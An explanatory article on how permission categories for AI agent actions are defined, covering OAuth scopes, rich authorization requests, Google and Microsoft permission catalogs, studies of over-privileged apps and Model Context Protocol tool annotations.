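# Who should define the categories used to authorize AI agent actions

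## How permission systems depend on categories

An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as reading and sending mail, editing files, booking travel and paying bills. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent as having a language model, tools, credentials and an objective, and choosing which actions to take. Credentials here are the keys and tokens that give a request access to another system. The delegator is the person or organization the agent acts for.

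Authorization is a system's decision about whether to allow an action before it takes effect. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish it from authentication, which only confirms who a party is. A mail server can verify that a request comes from a particular customer's agent and still have to determine whether that agent may delete mail.

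Nobody can make such decisions in advance for every possible message, file and payment, so people write permissions in categories, such as "read mail" or "pay a grocery store". The category set is the list of actions, recipients or purposes they can name, and the category setter is whoever writes and revises that list. The list limits which rules can be enforced. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that the requirements a runtime check can express depend on its available predicates, the yes-or-no tests the system can run. If no test exists for "the recipient is an accountant", nobody can enforce a rule about accountants, however clearly the delegator states it.

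### One instruction under three category sets

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to send last quarter's invoices to the firm's outside accountant. The owner's policy is that people who work for the firm may receive its financial records for bookkeeping, nobody else may, and the agent should ask whenever it is missing a fact it needs. Three systems would handle this policy as follows.

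| Category set | Actions | Recipients | Purposes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail only | read mail; send mail | no categories | no categories | allow |
| Inside/outside | read file; send file | inside the firm; outside the firm | no categories | refuse |
| Roles and purposes | share financial record; share other record | employee; contracted professional; anyone else | bookkeeping; marketing; other | ask |

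With the mail-only set, the owner must either allow sending to every recipient or block it entirely. An agent that cannot send mail is not much use, so the owner allows it and the invoices go out. The same permission would also have let the agent send them to a competitor. The instruction to ask about missing facts does not help here, because the system has no field for a recipient's role and so cannot detect that the role is missing.

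If the only categories are "inside" and "outside," an administrator has to fit "people who work for the firm" into one of them, and the software sorts people by email domain. The accountant has an address at a separate practice, so the system blocks invoices to the accountant but would allow the same invoices to go to a summer intern with an address at the firm.

The roles-and-purposes set does have a category for the accountant, but the owner never stated a purpose, so the system pauses and prompts for one. The owner answers "bookkeeping" and the invoices are sent. This is the closest of the three results to what the owner wanted, but it required interrupting the owner. Someone also had to record that this accountant is a contracted professional, and has to keep that record current.

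The mail-only set leaves out the two things an owner would care about most, who gets the invoices and what for. Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) tied the protection of information to the norms of its setting, so that a flow of information can be proper in one setting and a violation in another. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) breaks such a norm into five parts: sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information moves. For the invoices, the firm is the sender, the accountant is the recipient, the billed customers are the subjects, billing records are the type of information, and professional confidence is the condition. A description that leaves out one of these parts is ambiguous, and different people can read it in different ways. Two large survey experiments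 that Nissenbaum ran with Kirsten Martin support this.

In this theory, recipients are people in a role, so a physician receives a diagnosis as a physician. The inside/outside categories went wrong because they relied on the ending of an email address, which is a poor indicator of someone's role. South and colleagues apply the idea to agents by proposing separate credentials for separate settings, so that a service can reject an assistant's attempt to fill in a personal form from work documents.

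Nissenbaum treats purposes as defining the settings themselves, as curing disease partly defines healthcare, rather than as one of the theory's five parts. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked on the formal version of the theory in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), has pressed for a sixth part covering use. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", because a company can buy another company and acquire data that the two could never lawfully have exchanged. Similarly, only a rule about use would cover a case where the invoices reach the right accountant under the right condition and the accountant then mines them for new clients.

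### Over-grant

A permission usually allows more operations than the task requires. If P is the set of operations the permission allows and N is the set the task needs, the over-grant is P \ N, the operations in P that are not in N.

A simplified mailbox might have eight operations: list messages, search, read, download an attachment, write a draft, send, delete, and set a forwarding rule. If the invoices are attachments in the mailbox, the agent needs four of these: search, read, download and send. Any access the agent gets beyond those four depends on how the provider groups the operations into permissions.

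| The provider's categories | What the task requires | Operations allowed | Over-grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access (all eight) | full access | 8 | 4 |
| View (list, search, read, download); change (draft, send, delete, forward) | view and change | 8 | 4 |
| View; compose (draft, send); manage (delete, forward) | view and compose | 6 | 2 |
| One category per operation | four categories | 4 | 0 |

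How a permission system groups actions matters as much as how many categories it has. Splitting email actions into two categories instead of one doesn't help the account owner if sending is in the same category as deleting and forwarding. An agent allowed to send an invoice is then also allowed to set a rule that copies all future mail to a stranger.

Even the zero in the last row may be too low, because the size of an over-grant depends on how whoever measures it categorizes actions. If the mailbox has fifty contacts, "send" covers fifty possible acts and the task needs only one, so the over-grant is forty-nine. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) raises this objection to OAuth scopes, the permissions that each service names for itself, because a scope specifies an operator such as "send" but not the operands, such as which file and to whom.

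The surplus of permissions looks very large in real systems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs on the code-hosting site) over-privileged. The 1% figure may overstate the surplus, because someone may need a permission next month that nobody used last month. The paper also shows why people tolerate the surplus. An agent summarizing the open issues of one code repository needs two read-only tools. If the user then asks it to repair a broken build, it must be able to change code, and a third request may concern a different repository.

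Whether a permission is an over-grant therefore depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of the reusable instruction packages that agents load, defines over-grant this way, so the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. Security engineers have considered task-by-task permission the ideal since the 1970s. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organizations settled for coarser permissions attached to job roles because no one could reissue a human employee's permissions for every task.

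### Parents, children and unlisted actions

Long lists are hard to manage, so category setters often arrange them as a tree in which a grant on a parent covers its children. The clearest worked version comes from databases. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, attach to each piece of data a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, both drawn from a single purpose tree. Someone who wants the data states a purpose, and the system grants access if two conditions hold:

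- the stated purpose is an allowed purpose or a descendant of one;
- it is not a prohibited purpose, nor a descendant or an ancestor of one.

When a permission and a prohibition conflict, the prohibition wins. In their example tree, marketing contains direct marketing, which contains contact by email, phone and post. The data's label allows administration and direct marketing but prohibits direct email. Requests for phone or post contact are allowed, and requests for email are denied. A request that states only "direct marketing" is also denied, even though that purpose is on the allowed list, because it could include email. A prohibition therefore applies to the purposes above it in the tree as well as those below it.

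The tree also shows how much power designers have when they decide where a category goes. Byun and colleagues put both special offers and service updates under direct email, so a customer who prohibits direct email loses notices about a service they already use along with the advertising. If service updates were under administration instead, the same prohibition would block only the special offers.

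Something similar can happen to the firm in the invoice example if the owner grants the agent a parent category called "financial records" and the software provider later files payroll under it. The agent can then send out salaries without the owner making any new decision.

When an action is on no list, a system can refuse it, permit it or ask. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that the system should deny any action it can't confirm is authorized, even when the cause is a network outage. They add that a human delegate might use judgment to resolve an ambiguity, whereas an automated one acts as far as its rules permit. Refusal is the safer default, but it prohibits every action the category setter leaves out. If the mail provider adds a "send later" feature and forgets to categorize it,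 no agent can use it. If the provider puts it under "compose", the default doesn't apply, and every agent with that permission can use the feature immediately.

### Why purposes need declaring

A system can identify the action from the request, because a request to delete a message must specify deletion. It can often check the recipient too, by matching the address against a directory of people and roles, if someone keeps the directory up to date. It cannot identify the purpose from the request, because a message that sends invoices to an accountant for bookkeeping is identical to one that sends them to the same accountant to use for poaching customers.

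Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) worked out how much an outside observer can determine about an action's purpose in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. On their account, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor models the situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of step-by-step choices with uncertain results, and scores each action in each state by how well it serves the purpose. If no optimal plan contains the action, it was not for that purpose.

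In their example, a hospital physician forwards a patient's record to a private practice that the physician also owns and that analyzes X-rays. If the record was sent before anyone took an X-ray, the practice had nothing to analyze, so the purpose cannot have been treatment. If it was sent afterwards, the purpose could be treatment or profit, and an auditor who sees only the behavior cannot be sure which. The method can therefore rule out a purpose in some cases but cannot prove one. It also requires an accurate model of the physician's options and assumes that the physician plans rationally, which would be a strong assumption to make about software such as a mail server.

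Working systems check whether a user is allowed to claim a purpose, without establishing that the claim is true. In the design by Byun and colleagues, users state their purpose and the software checks whether their role entitles them to claim it. A member of the email marketing team can claim "service update" if an administrator has marked that person as responsible for such updates. Agents add another weakness, because a declared purpose may be lost between systems. Bucci and Lu warn that a credential can authorize a class of actions without capturing the purposes or conditions of the original grant.

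### Choices that disappear from view

The examples so far treat the categories as fixed, but somebody wrote them, for reasons that are often hard to recover later. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification in medicine, nursing and government, argue that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and not bad in itself, but they worry that people stop seeing the choice once it is built into forms, software and habit. The original International Classification of Diseases had some 200 entries because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use, a reason that a physician looking for a missing disease would probably not have guessed.

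Money can also affect how detailed the categories are. Bowker and Star describe a health insurer whose doctors wanted very detailed codes so they could bill each procedure separately, while data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted broad ones for efficiency. Outsiders saw only the finished codebook and forms.

When such a contest goes badly, the result may be standards capture, in which a group controls a standard and the standard serves that group's interests at the expense of others it affects. A mail provider that controls its own categories and groups sending with deleting because its engineers found that convenient has written a clumsy category, but this is not capture. It is capture if the provider leaves out "export mail to another service" so that no agent can help a customer leave. Bowker and Star come close to the idea when they write that the choice of whose voice decides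 is sometimes "an exercise of pure power". They also observe that standards are slow and expensive to change, which suggests why capture would last.

However, the people who write the categories may not control how they are used. Nursing researchers at the University of Iowa cataloged 336 nursing interventions, partly to draw attention to work that hospitals had included in the price of the room. Bowker and Star point out that the catalog also makes nurses easier to monitor and could help a hospital give some of their tasks to lower-paid staff.

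Defining the categories therefore involves three jobs that different parties can do: writing the categories, deciding whether a particular act or person falls under one, and settling disputes about that decision. Apartheid South Africa concentrated these jobs to an extreme degree. The state drew up the racial groups and assigned people to them. More than 100,000 people formally appealed their classification, and most lost.

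In the invoice example, the software provider writes the category "contracted professional", and the firm's administrator decides that the accountant belongs in it. If the accountant's contract lapsed last month and the agent sends the invoices anyway, the owner, the administrator and the provider may disagree about whether the system worked, and the category set doesn't settle which of them is right. The work is divided differently for Model Context Protocol annotations, where the protocol's designers supply the vocabulary and tool makers decide which labels fit their own tools.

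## OAuth scopes, where each service names its own permissions

OAuth is a protocol that lets people give software limited use of an account they hold with another company. It is older than AI agents, but *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) describes it as a widely preferred way to give agents access to outside resources. The company that provides the account defines OAuth's permissions, which are called scopes. Each scope is a text label that stands for a bundle of operations.

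### From request to token

Before OAuth, an outside application usually needed the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks: the application had to store the password, it got much broader access than it needed, and users could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents particular permissions for a limited time.

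Suppose the owner of the small firm connects an agent to the firm's mailbox. In OAuth's terms, the owner is the resource owner and the agent is the client. The mail provider runs an authorization server, which issues tokens, and a resource server, which holds the mail.

1. The agent sends the owner's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier, the scopes it wants and a return address.
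2. The authorization server checks who the owner is and shows a consent screen describing the access. The owner approves or refuses.
3. If the owner approves, the server sends the browser back to the agent's address with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the authorization server and identifies itself, which keeps the token out of the browser.
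5. The server checks the code and the return address and issues an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the agent can use later to get new access tokens.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request for mail. The resource server checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then serves or refuses it.

The owner takes part only in step 2, after the agent has picked scopes from the provider's list. The standard allows the authorization server to grant less than the agent requested, as long as it tells the agent, so a provider could let the owner untick individual scopes but doesn't have to. A scope such as "send mail" covers every recipient, like the mail-only category set.

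Hardt's 2012 standard leaves the content of scopes almost entirely to the service. It requires scopes to be written as case-sensitive strings, separated by spaces and in any order, with each string adding some access. The authorization server defines the strings and should document them. The standard contains no scope that every mail provider must support, and it doesn't prevent a provider from including deletion in a scope called "read". An industry can agree on common scopes, as makers of health software have done with SMART on FHIR, but OAuth doesn't require this.

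This arrangement works for a developer who reads a service's documentation and writes the right scopes into an application. But an agent that encounters an unfamiliar service mid-task may have to infer what a scope permits from its name alone.

### How Google and Microsoft divide their services

Google and Microsoft both publish tables showing which permission authorizes which operation in their APIs, the interfaces that let outside software use their services. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analyzed 23,852 operations from 517 Google APIs and the 919 permissions of Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's workplace services.

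Google organizes its scopes by product, so Gmail has 14 and Calendar has a separate set. Microsoft keeps one large catalog, with names that combine an area, an operation and a reach, such as `Directory.Read.All`. It also distinguishes software acting for a signed-in user from software acting on its own, and permission granted for one does not cover the other. Almost every Microsoft permission has a flag that shows whether an administrator must consent and a privilege level from 1 to 4, while Google publishes no such levels.

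Google defines its mail scopes by what an app can do in a mailbox, not by what the messages are about, so there is no scope for "emails about flights". Uber has a feature that looks for flight confirmations so it can offer rides on arrival, WellyBox collects receipts, and TripIt assembles itineraries. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) found that all three request access to every email and to settings such as filters and labels. Notability, a note-taking app, similarly asks to see, edit, create and delete every file in a user's Google Drive in order to back up its own notes there.

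A service can have many scopes that can't be ranked from narrowest to broadest. Xu found a group of seven Gmail scopes in which none covers everything another does. Google Chat has a group of 18 because it separates access to messages, spaces and memberships. Many other scopes differ only in name. Among the Google APIs with at least two scopes, 5,879 of 8,952 pairs of scopes authorize exactly the same operations.

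Google also lets developers choose among alternative scopes for the same operation, any of which is enough. About 46% of its operations list more than one scope, and one lists 73. As a result, two applications that do the same thing can present different consent screens.

Many other services barely divide access. Xu ran the same analysis on 1,263 API descriptions from the public directory APIs.guru and found no competing permissions to compare, mostly because those descriptions specify how software logs in but not what the login allows.

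### Structured requests

A scope is a fixed label, so it can't include an amount of money or the name of a payee. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field called `authorization_details` that can. Where a scope might permit "payments", the new field can specify a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A at a particular account number. The consent screen can then show those details, and the bank can refuse a payment that doesn't match them.

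The field holds one or more objects. Each must have a `type`, such as "payment_initiation", and can include common fields such as the actions requested, the kinds of data and the location of the service. When an object lists several values, the request covers every combination of them. An agent that uses one object to ask to read and write contacts and photos is therefore requesting four permissions. If it only needs to read contacts and write photos, it has requested two more than it needs. It can avoid this by sending a separate object for each need.

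The owner of the firm could use something like this to limit an agent to sending invoices to the accountant, but only if the mail provider has defined a type with a field for recipients. In the specification by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the authorization server controls what each type means and which fields it may contain, and it must reject any request with an unknown type or field. If the provider left out recipients, an agent that adds the accountant's address to its request gets an error.

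Types defined by different services are also hard to compare. "Write" may include permission to read in one API but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to determine whether one arbitrary request is for more access than another. A company that uses ten services would need to learn ten sets of rules before it could enforce a policy such as "never approve more access than last time".

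The standard also does not specify how an agent learns which types exist. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that each authorization server publish a machine-readable template for every type it accepts. When an agent's token is insufficient, the service could reply with the types it requires or with a completed object for the agent to submit. A template shows an agent how to fill in a valid payment request, but the agent still has to work out whether the task calls for a payment. The draft allows a plain-language description of each type but forbids client software from relying on it for authorization decisions.

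A completed object saves the agent from composing a request, but it also lets the service choose how much access the agent asks for. If a storage service replies to every refused request with an object covering the whole drive, an agent that submits whatever it receives will ask the user for access to the whole drive.

### Definitions published by the service

*AAuth Rich Resource Requests (R3)* (Hardt, 2026), an exploratory draft by the editor of the 2012 standard, starts from the service's own description of its operations. Under RFC 9396, the agent must construct an object in a format it may never have seen, whereas under R3 it names the operations it wants in a format it already uses to call the service. The service then supplies the definition that the authorization server and the user will consider.

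The draft supports seven such formats, which it calls vocabularies. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Another is OpenAPI, a widely used format for describing web services. In Hardt's calendar example, a grant would work as follows:

1. The agent asks the calendar service for permission to create and update events, using the operation names in the service's published description.
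2. The service finds a document it has written that covers those operations. It returns a signed token containing the document's address and its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the document.
3. The authorization server fetches the document, checks the hash and decides which operations to allow. A separate service shows the user the document's plain-language explanation, which includes a warning that "Sent meeting invitations cannot be unsent".
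4. The agent receives a token that lists some operations as granted and others as conditional. The calendar service performs the granted ones immediately. If creating an event is conditional, the authorization server first examines the details of that particular event.

The hash helps when a provider adds payroll to "financial records" after a user has approved that category. The token lists the operations and identifies the exact document behind the approval, so editing the document later doesn't change what the user agreed to. But the hash protects only the definition, so it stays the same if a provider rewrites the software behind an operation and keeps the operation's name.

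The conditional list could handle the invoice by requiring the authorization server to check each message, including the accountant's address, before allowing it to be sent. Someone would still have to give the server a rule about accountants.

R3 changes who has to write the definition more than who controls the categories. Under RFC 9396, the agent fills in a form that the authorization server's operator designed. R3 instead has the agent pick from the service's list of operations, and the service describes what they do. The agent can't read that description, because only the authorization server and the service that seeks the user's consent may fetch it.

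The shared formats don't give operations common names either. In Hardt's examples, creating a calendar event is `create_calendar_event` in MCP, `createEvent` in OpenAPI and `CreateCalendarEvent` in GraphQL, another format for describing services. A user who wants to stop agents from creating events anywhere would need someone to match up the names, service by service.

R3 extends a larger proposal, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026). By late September 2026, that proposal had reached version 11 but was still an individual draft that no standards body had endorsed.

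### When there is no smallest permission

Security advice often tells developers to request the smallest permission that will do the job. Xu tested whether the Google and Microsoft catalogs always contain one. The analysis treats a task T as a set of operations and uses these definitions:

- M(s) is the set of operations that scope s allows. Scope s is no larger than scope t if M(s) ⊆ M(t), which means that t allows everything s does.
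- A grant F is a set of scopes. Its footprint, A(F), contains every operation that at least one of those scopes allows.
- F is sufficient for the task if T ⊆ A(F).
- A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own.

A task can have several minimal grants. Suppose an agent only needs to read mail, and the provider offers one scope for reading and deleting and another for reading and sending. Either scope is sufficient, and neither includes all the permissions of the other, so both are minimal and there is no single smallest grant. Such grants form an antichain, a set in which no member contains another.

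Xu's main Google example is reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes are minimal for this task:

| Scope | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

An owner worried about an agent deleting data would choose the read-only scope, while one worried about an agent seeing too much would choose `bigquery`. Some of the 61 changes listed under the read-only scope are probably reads that Xu's method misclassified, because it infers changes mainly from the type of web request.

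To measure how common such cases are, Xu generated tasks from the vendors' tables rather than observing agents in use. Each Google task included all the operations on one type of resource, and each Microsoft task included operations with similar addresses.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no unique smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
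| Microsoft Graph, acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one resource at a time | 2,822 | 3.2% |

These percentages describe the catalogs and can't predict how often a working agent will face the choice. An agent that works mainly with a few badly divided resources would face it constantly, and one that only reads calendars might never face it. The same sets of competing grants also recur across tasks. The 90 affected Google tasks involve only 24 distinct sets, and the 147 affected tasks for work users involve 51. Xu links Google's lower rate to its finer scopes within each service.

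The choice of grant can greatly change how much an agent is allowed to do. Either of two minimal grants lets an agent edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, but one allows 6 operations and the other allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the figures are 248 and 12,247. These are extreme cases, but across the distinct sets of competing grants, the widest typically allows twice as many operations as the narrowest on Google and three to four times as many in the two main Microsoft modes.

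Microsoft's privilege levels often don't help with these choices, because both permissions have the same level in 67.4% of competing pairs for work users and 74.4% for software acting on its own. For example, either `Directory.ReadWrite.All` or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` can be used to list and create permission grants. Both are level 4, but the first reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which software calls an operation) and the second reaches 11. The equal rating is more defensible than the counts suggest, because software that can create permission grants may be able to hand out further access, which could make 11 endpoints as dangerous as 355. Xu's footprints count every operation equally, whether it reads a label or deletes an account.

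The levels are also coarse in general. In about 61% of pairs where one grant's footprint lay strictly inside the other's, both grants had the same level. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the extra ties among competing grants nearly disappeared.

Because Google's catalog has no levels, Xu applied a five-step ladder based on FORTIS, a benchmark that tests whether agents take excessive privileges. The ladder rated 90.7% to 98.7% of competing Google grants equal. A simpler version, based only on the type of web request, rated 92.0% equal on Google and 89.0% to 92.0% on Microsoft Graph, which suggests that the ties depend more on the ladder than on the catalog.

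More detailed measurement doesn't settle every case, because someone still has to decide which risk matters more when the measures disagree. Xu compared grants by the operations they allowed, the operations that changed something, the services they reached and their access to administrative functions. At least two of these measures disagreed about which grant was smaller for 28.7% of competing Google pairs, and for 15.7% to 23.4% in the two main Microsoft modes.

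When two grants are both sufficient for a task, the vendor could remove the choice between them by adding a permission that covers only the operations they share. The task lies within those operations, so the new permission would be sufficient and smaller than either grant. Users and agent developers can't add it themselves. In many cases the vendor would need to add a fairly ordinary permission, such as one midway between a broad and a narrow permission in an existing area. Other cases would require a permission that spans services the vendor deliberately keeps apart.

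Xu also had six frontier models from different vendors choose among grants. In one experiment, every option was minimal and the models saw only the permission names. They chose the option with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. All six agreed on only 39.8% of the sets of options. When Xu added the number of operations to each option, the models chose the one with the fewest 79.9% of the time. Three models chose it almost every time, and the other three between 53.1% and 76.5% of the time.

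In another experiment, the models chose from a mix of minimal and unnecessarily large grants, with instructions to add as little authority as possible. Across 1,708 decisions, they picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, the one with the fewest operations 74.1% of the time, and one that was smallest on all four measures 66.7% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as small as the chosen grant on every measure and smaller on at least one. Those choices are hard to defend under any weighting of the four risks, but a benchmark that checks only for minimality would count nearly all of them as correct.

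The models answered multiple-choice questions, whereas a working agent has to write its own request and might ask for too little or invent a scope. Still, the results suggest that letting a model choose the scopes doesn't make the choice consistent. When Xu repeated questions with some randomness in the models' output, a model gave the same answer all five times in 73.7% of cases. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Systems such as MiniScope, which computes a set of permissions for each task, could do this on their existing approval screens.

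### Applications that ask for too much

Li and colleagues installed 62 applications from Google's Workspace Marketplace, both popular and obscure, and stopped when ten in a row had added no new type of data or API. Fifty of them, or 81%, asked for more access than they needed.

Two of the researchers independently read each application's description, inferred what access it needed and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They also examined 11 randomly chosen applications more closely, including three open-source ones whose code they could read. Zotero, a citation manager, requested full control of every Drive file but only read and edited citations in particular documents. The education platform Canvas requested the same control but only read files.

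For most of the applications, though, the judgment is based on a public description, which may leave out a feature that needs the extra access. Even in the closer study, the researchers could not see what closed-source applications did on their own servers. The sample came from the marketplace's recommendations and the researchers' own accounts, and it leaned toward workplace software, so 81% isn't an estimate for OAuth applications in general.

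The figure also combines two causes of excess access, Google's broad scopes and developers' failure to use narrower ones, and better categories would fix only the first. Uber had no narrower scope for flight emails, so Google's categories are responsible for that excess. Canvas is less clear, because Google separates reading from writing in several of its services. Doodle, a scheduling application, downloads full calendar events with titles and descriptions but displays only blocks of free time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that Google's scopes are too coarse, but they also report that Google Calendar has a "free or busy" scope, which sounds sufficient for at least part of what Doodle does.

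OAuthHub, the proposed remedy, lets application developers define the access. It runs on the user's phone or computer, where it collects data from Google under a broad grant, filters it and passes on the result. For Uber, a developer would chain five steps that fetch the mail, select the relevant fields, keep messages about flights, extract the dates and send those to Uber. The user approves this chain instead of a scope.

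The arrangement moves much of the work of defining categories from Google to the application's developer, who works within a set of 13 building blocks that the researchers chose. It still requires a trusted device that holds the broad grant, and that device must be online. The need to be online ruled out 6 of the 218 applications in a wider survey, including tools that must react when a colleague changes some code. An agent that works overnight in a data center could have the same problem.

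### What finer permissions cost

Providers have reasons to keep scopes broad. Li and colleagues, who want finer access, accept that Google would struggle to build a separate permission for receipts, itineraries and every other need, and that developers would struggle to learn them all. Changing a scope is also slow, because existing applications depend on the old one. Each additional permission also gives users more to read on a consent screen.

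The researchers tested the effect on users with an online survey. They recruited 100 people in the United States and discarded four responses that failed an attention check. Each participant considered requests from Zoom, Uber and Notability, and saw either the ordinary Google screen or OAuthHub's narrower request for each.

| Application | Understood the Google request | Understood the OAuthHub request | Fall in the share unlikely to grant access |
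|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Uber | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| Notability | 91% | 96% | 78% |

With a narrower request, the share of people who said they were unlikely to grant Zoom access fell from 42.5% to 12.0%. People understood Uber's version somewhat less well, but most could follow a narrower request, which suggests that finer permissions are not simply too confusing. Providers might also benefit from them, because more users would agree to connect their accounts.

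The two screens differed in more than the amount of access, however. OAuthHub's version also told people that their own device would process the data, gave a step-by-step explanation, and previewed what the application would receive. Some of the improvement may have come from these features. Participants considered only three requests, and a question about each one prompted them to think about what it allowed. We can't tell from the survey how carefully they would read the twentieth request of the day, when the concern about attention is strongest. Their choices also had no consequences for them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently with real accounts.

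The evidence on developers has a similar gap. Eighteen computer science students completed programming tasks in an average of 9.1 minutes with OAuthHub and 18.0 minutes with the ordinary Google tools. Their filters withheld 96% of emails and 97% of calendar events in a test collection, so narrowing access didn't have to slow them down. But the researchers didn't require the students to declare scopes when they used Google's tools. The study therefore measured how long it takes to write a filter, not the effort of finding the right scope in a long list, which providers would point to.

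Agents increase the number of permission requests because they often discover partway through a task what access they need. Each missing scope can produce a refusal and another consent screen. Jia and Peng of Huawei propose that services list the scopes each tool requires, so that an agent can combine them in advance and make one request to each authorization server. For a task that involves reading and updating a document and creating a calendar event, the agent would request write access to the drive and the calendar. It could omit read access to the drive only if the service defines write access to include reading.

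Requesting all the permissions at once saves interruptions, but the agent then holds every permission until the task ends, and perhaps longer. Jia and Peng recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it at the end. They also warn of "blind signing", in which a user approves a long list of scopes without understanding it. To address this, they suggest grouping the scopes on the consent screen by the step that needs them.

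Xu's results suggest that asking for permissions step by step wouldn't usually leave an agent with too much access, at least on Google. In 23,448 artificial workflows, software that took the narrowest available permission at each step ended up with a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. The main reasons to make a single request are therefore to save the user's time and avoid failures halfway through a task. Grouping scopes by step would make that request easier to read, but if the only scope for saving a note also permits deleting every file in the drive, the user still has to approve both.

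## Model Context Protocol annotations, where tool makers label their own tools

MCP, which now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, gives tool makers four labels for describing their own tools. The maker of the application that runs the agent decides whether the labels have any effect. The application can use a label to decide whether to run a tool immediately or ask the user first, but the label doesn't grant or withhold access as an OAuth scope does.

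### From tool list to tool call

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox. A host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or coding assistant. The host runs the language model and passes its requests to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes the exchange:

1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, along with any annotations, which is MCP's name for the labels.
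2. The model picks a tool that suits the user's request and fills in the inputs.
3. The host runs the tool, asks the user or refuses. This is where annotations can make a difference.
4. If the call goes ahead, the host sends a `tools/call` request, and the server does the work and returns the result.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but it requires neither.

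### Four labels and their defaults

Each label is a true-or-false field. The field reference, Model Context Protocol (2025), defines them as follows:

| Label | Meaning if true | Value if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false |
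| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside parties, as a web search does | true |

The second and third labels matter only for tools that aren't read-only, so the 16 possible combinations of the four true-or-false labels have only ten distinct meanings, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

The defaults are worst-case values, so a host that follows them treats an unlabeled tool as one that changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. An unlabeled weather tool therefore gets the same treatment as an unlabeled tool that deletes databases.

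Even careful makers can disagree about the definitions. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, treat deletion as idempotent, because deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) advises against the idempotent label for a tool that deletes users, but applies it to a tool that sends automated notifications. Trofimov and Novikov's reading fits the definition better, and Vaughan's label for the notification tool is doubtful because a notification sent twice will usually arrive twice. `openWorldHint` is also vague, as a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges, because "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine.

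### A private file and a public post

Suppose the small firm's agent has one tool that reads files on the owner's computer, including the payroll, and another that publishes posts on a public website. Honest makers would label them like this:

| Label | Read a private file | Publish a public post |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | true | false |
| `destructiveHint` | doesn't apply | false |
| `idempotentHint` | doesn't apply | false |
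| `openWorldHint` | false | true |

The file reader has the mildest labels, the same as a tool that reads the computer's clock, because no label covers how sensitive the data is. The publishing tool is labeled non-destructive because a new post doesn't delete or overwrite anything. A tool that adds appointments to the owner's private online calendar would have the same four labels as the publishing tool, although nobody else sees the appointments. The labels don't record who receives the information or whether the owner can take it back.

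Trofimov and Novikov examine what happens when an agent needs to undo something. In their example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels, but the flight is non-refundable. The labels have no way to mark that difference between bookings. The paper lists eight such failures, including paying an invoice twice because the first confirmation got lost, and works out what a tool would have to provide to rule out each one. The labels don't fully express any of those requirements. `idempotentHint` comes closest, because it marks a tool as safe to retry, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether the first payment went through.

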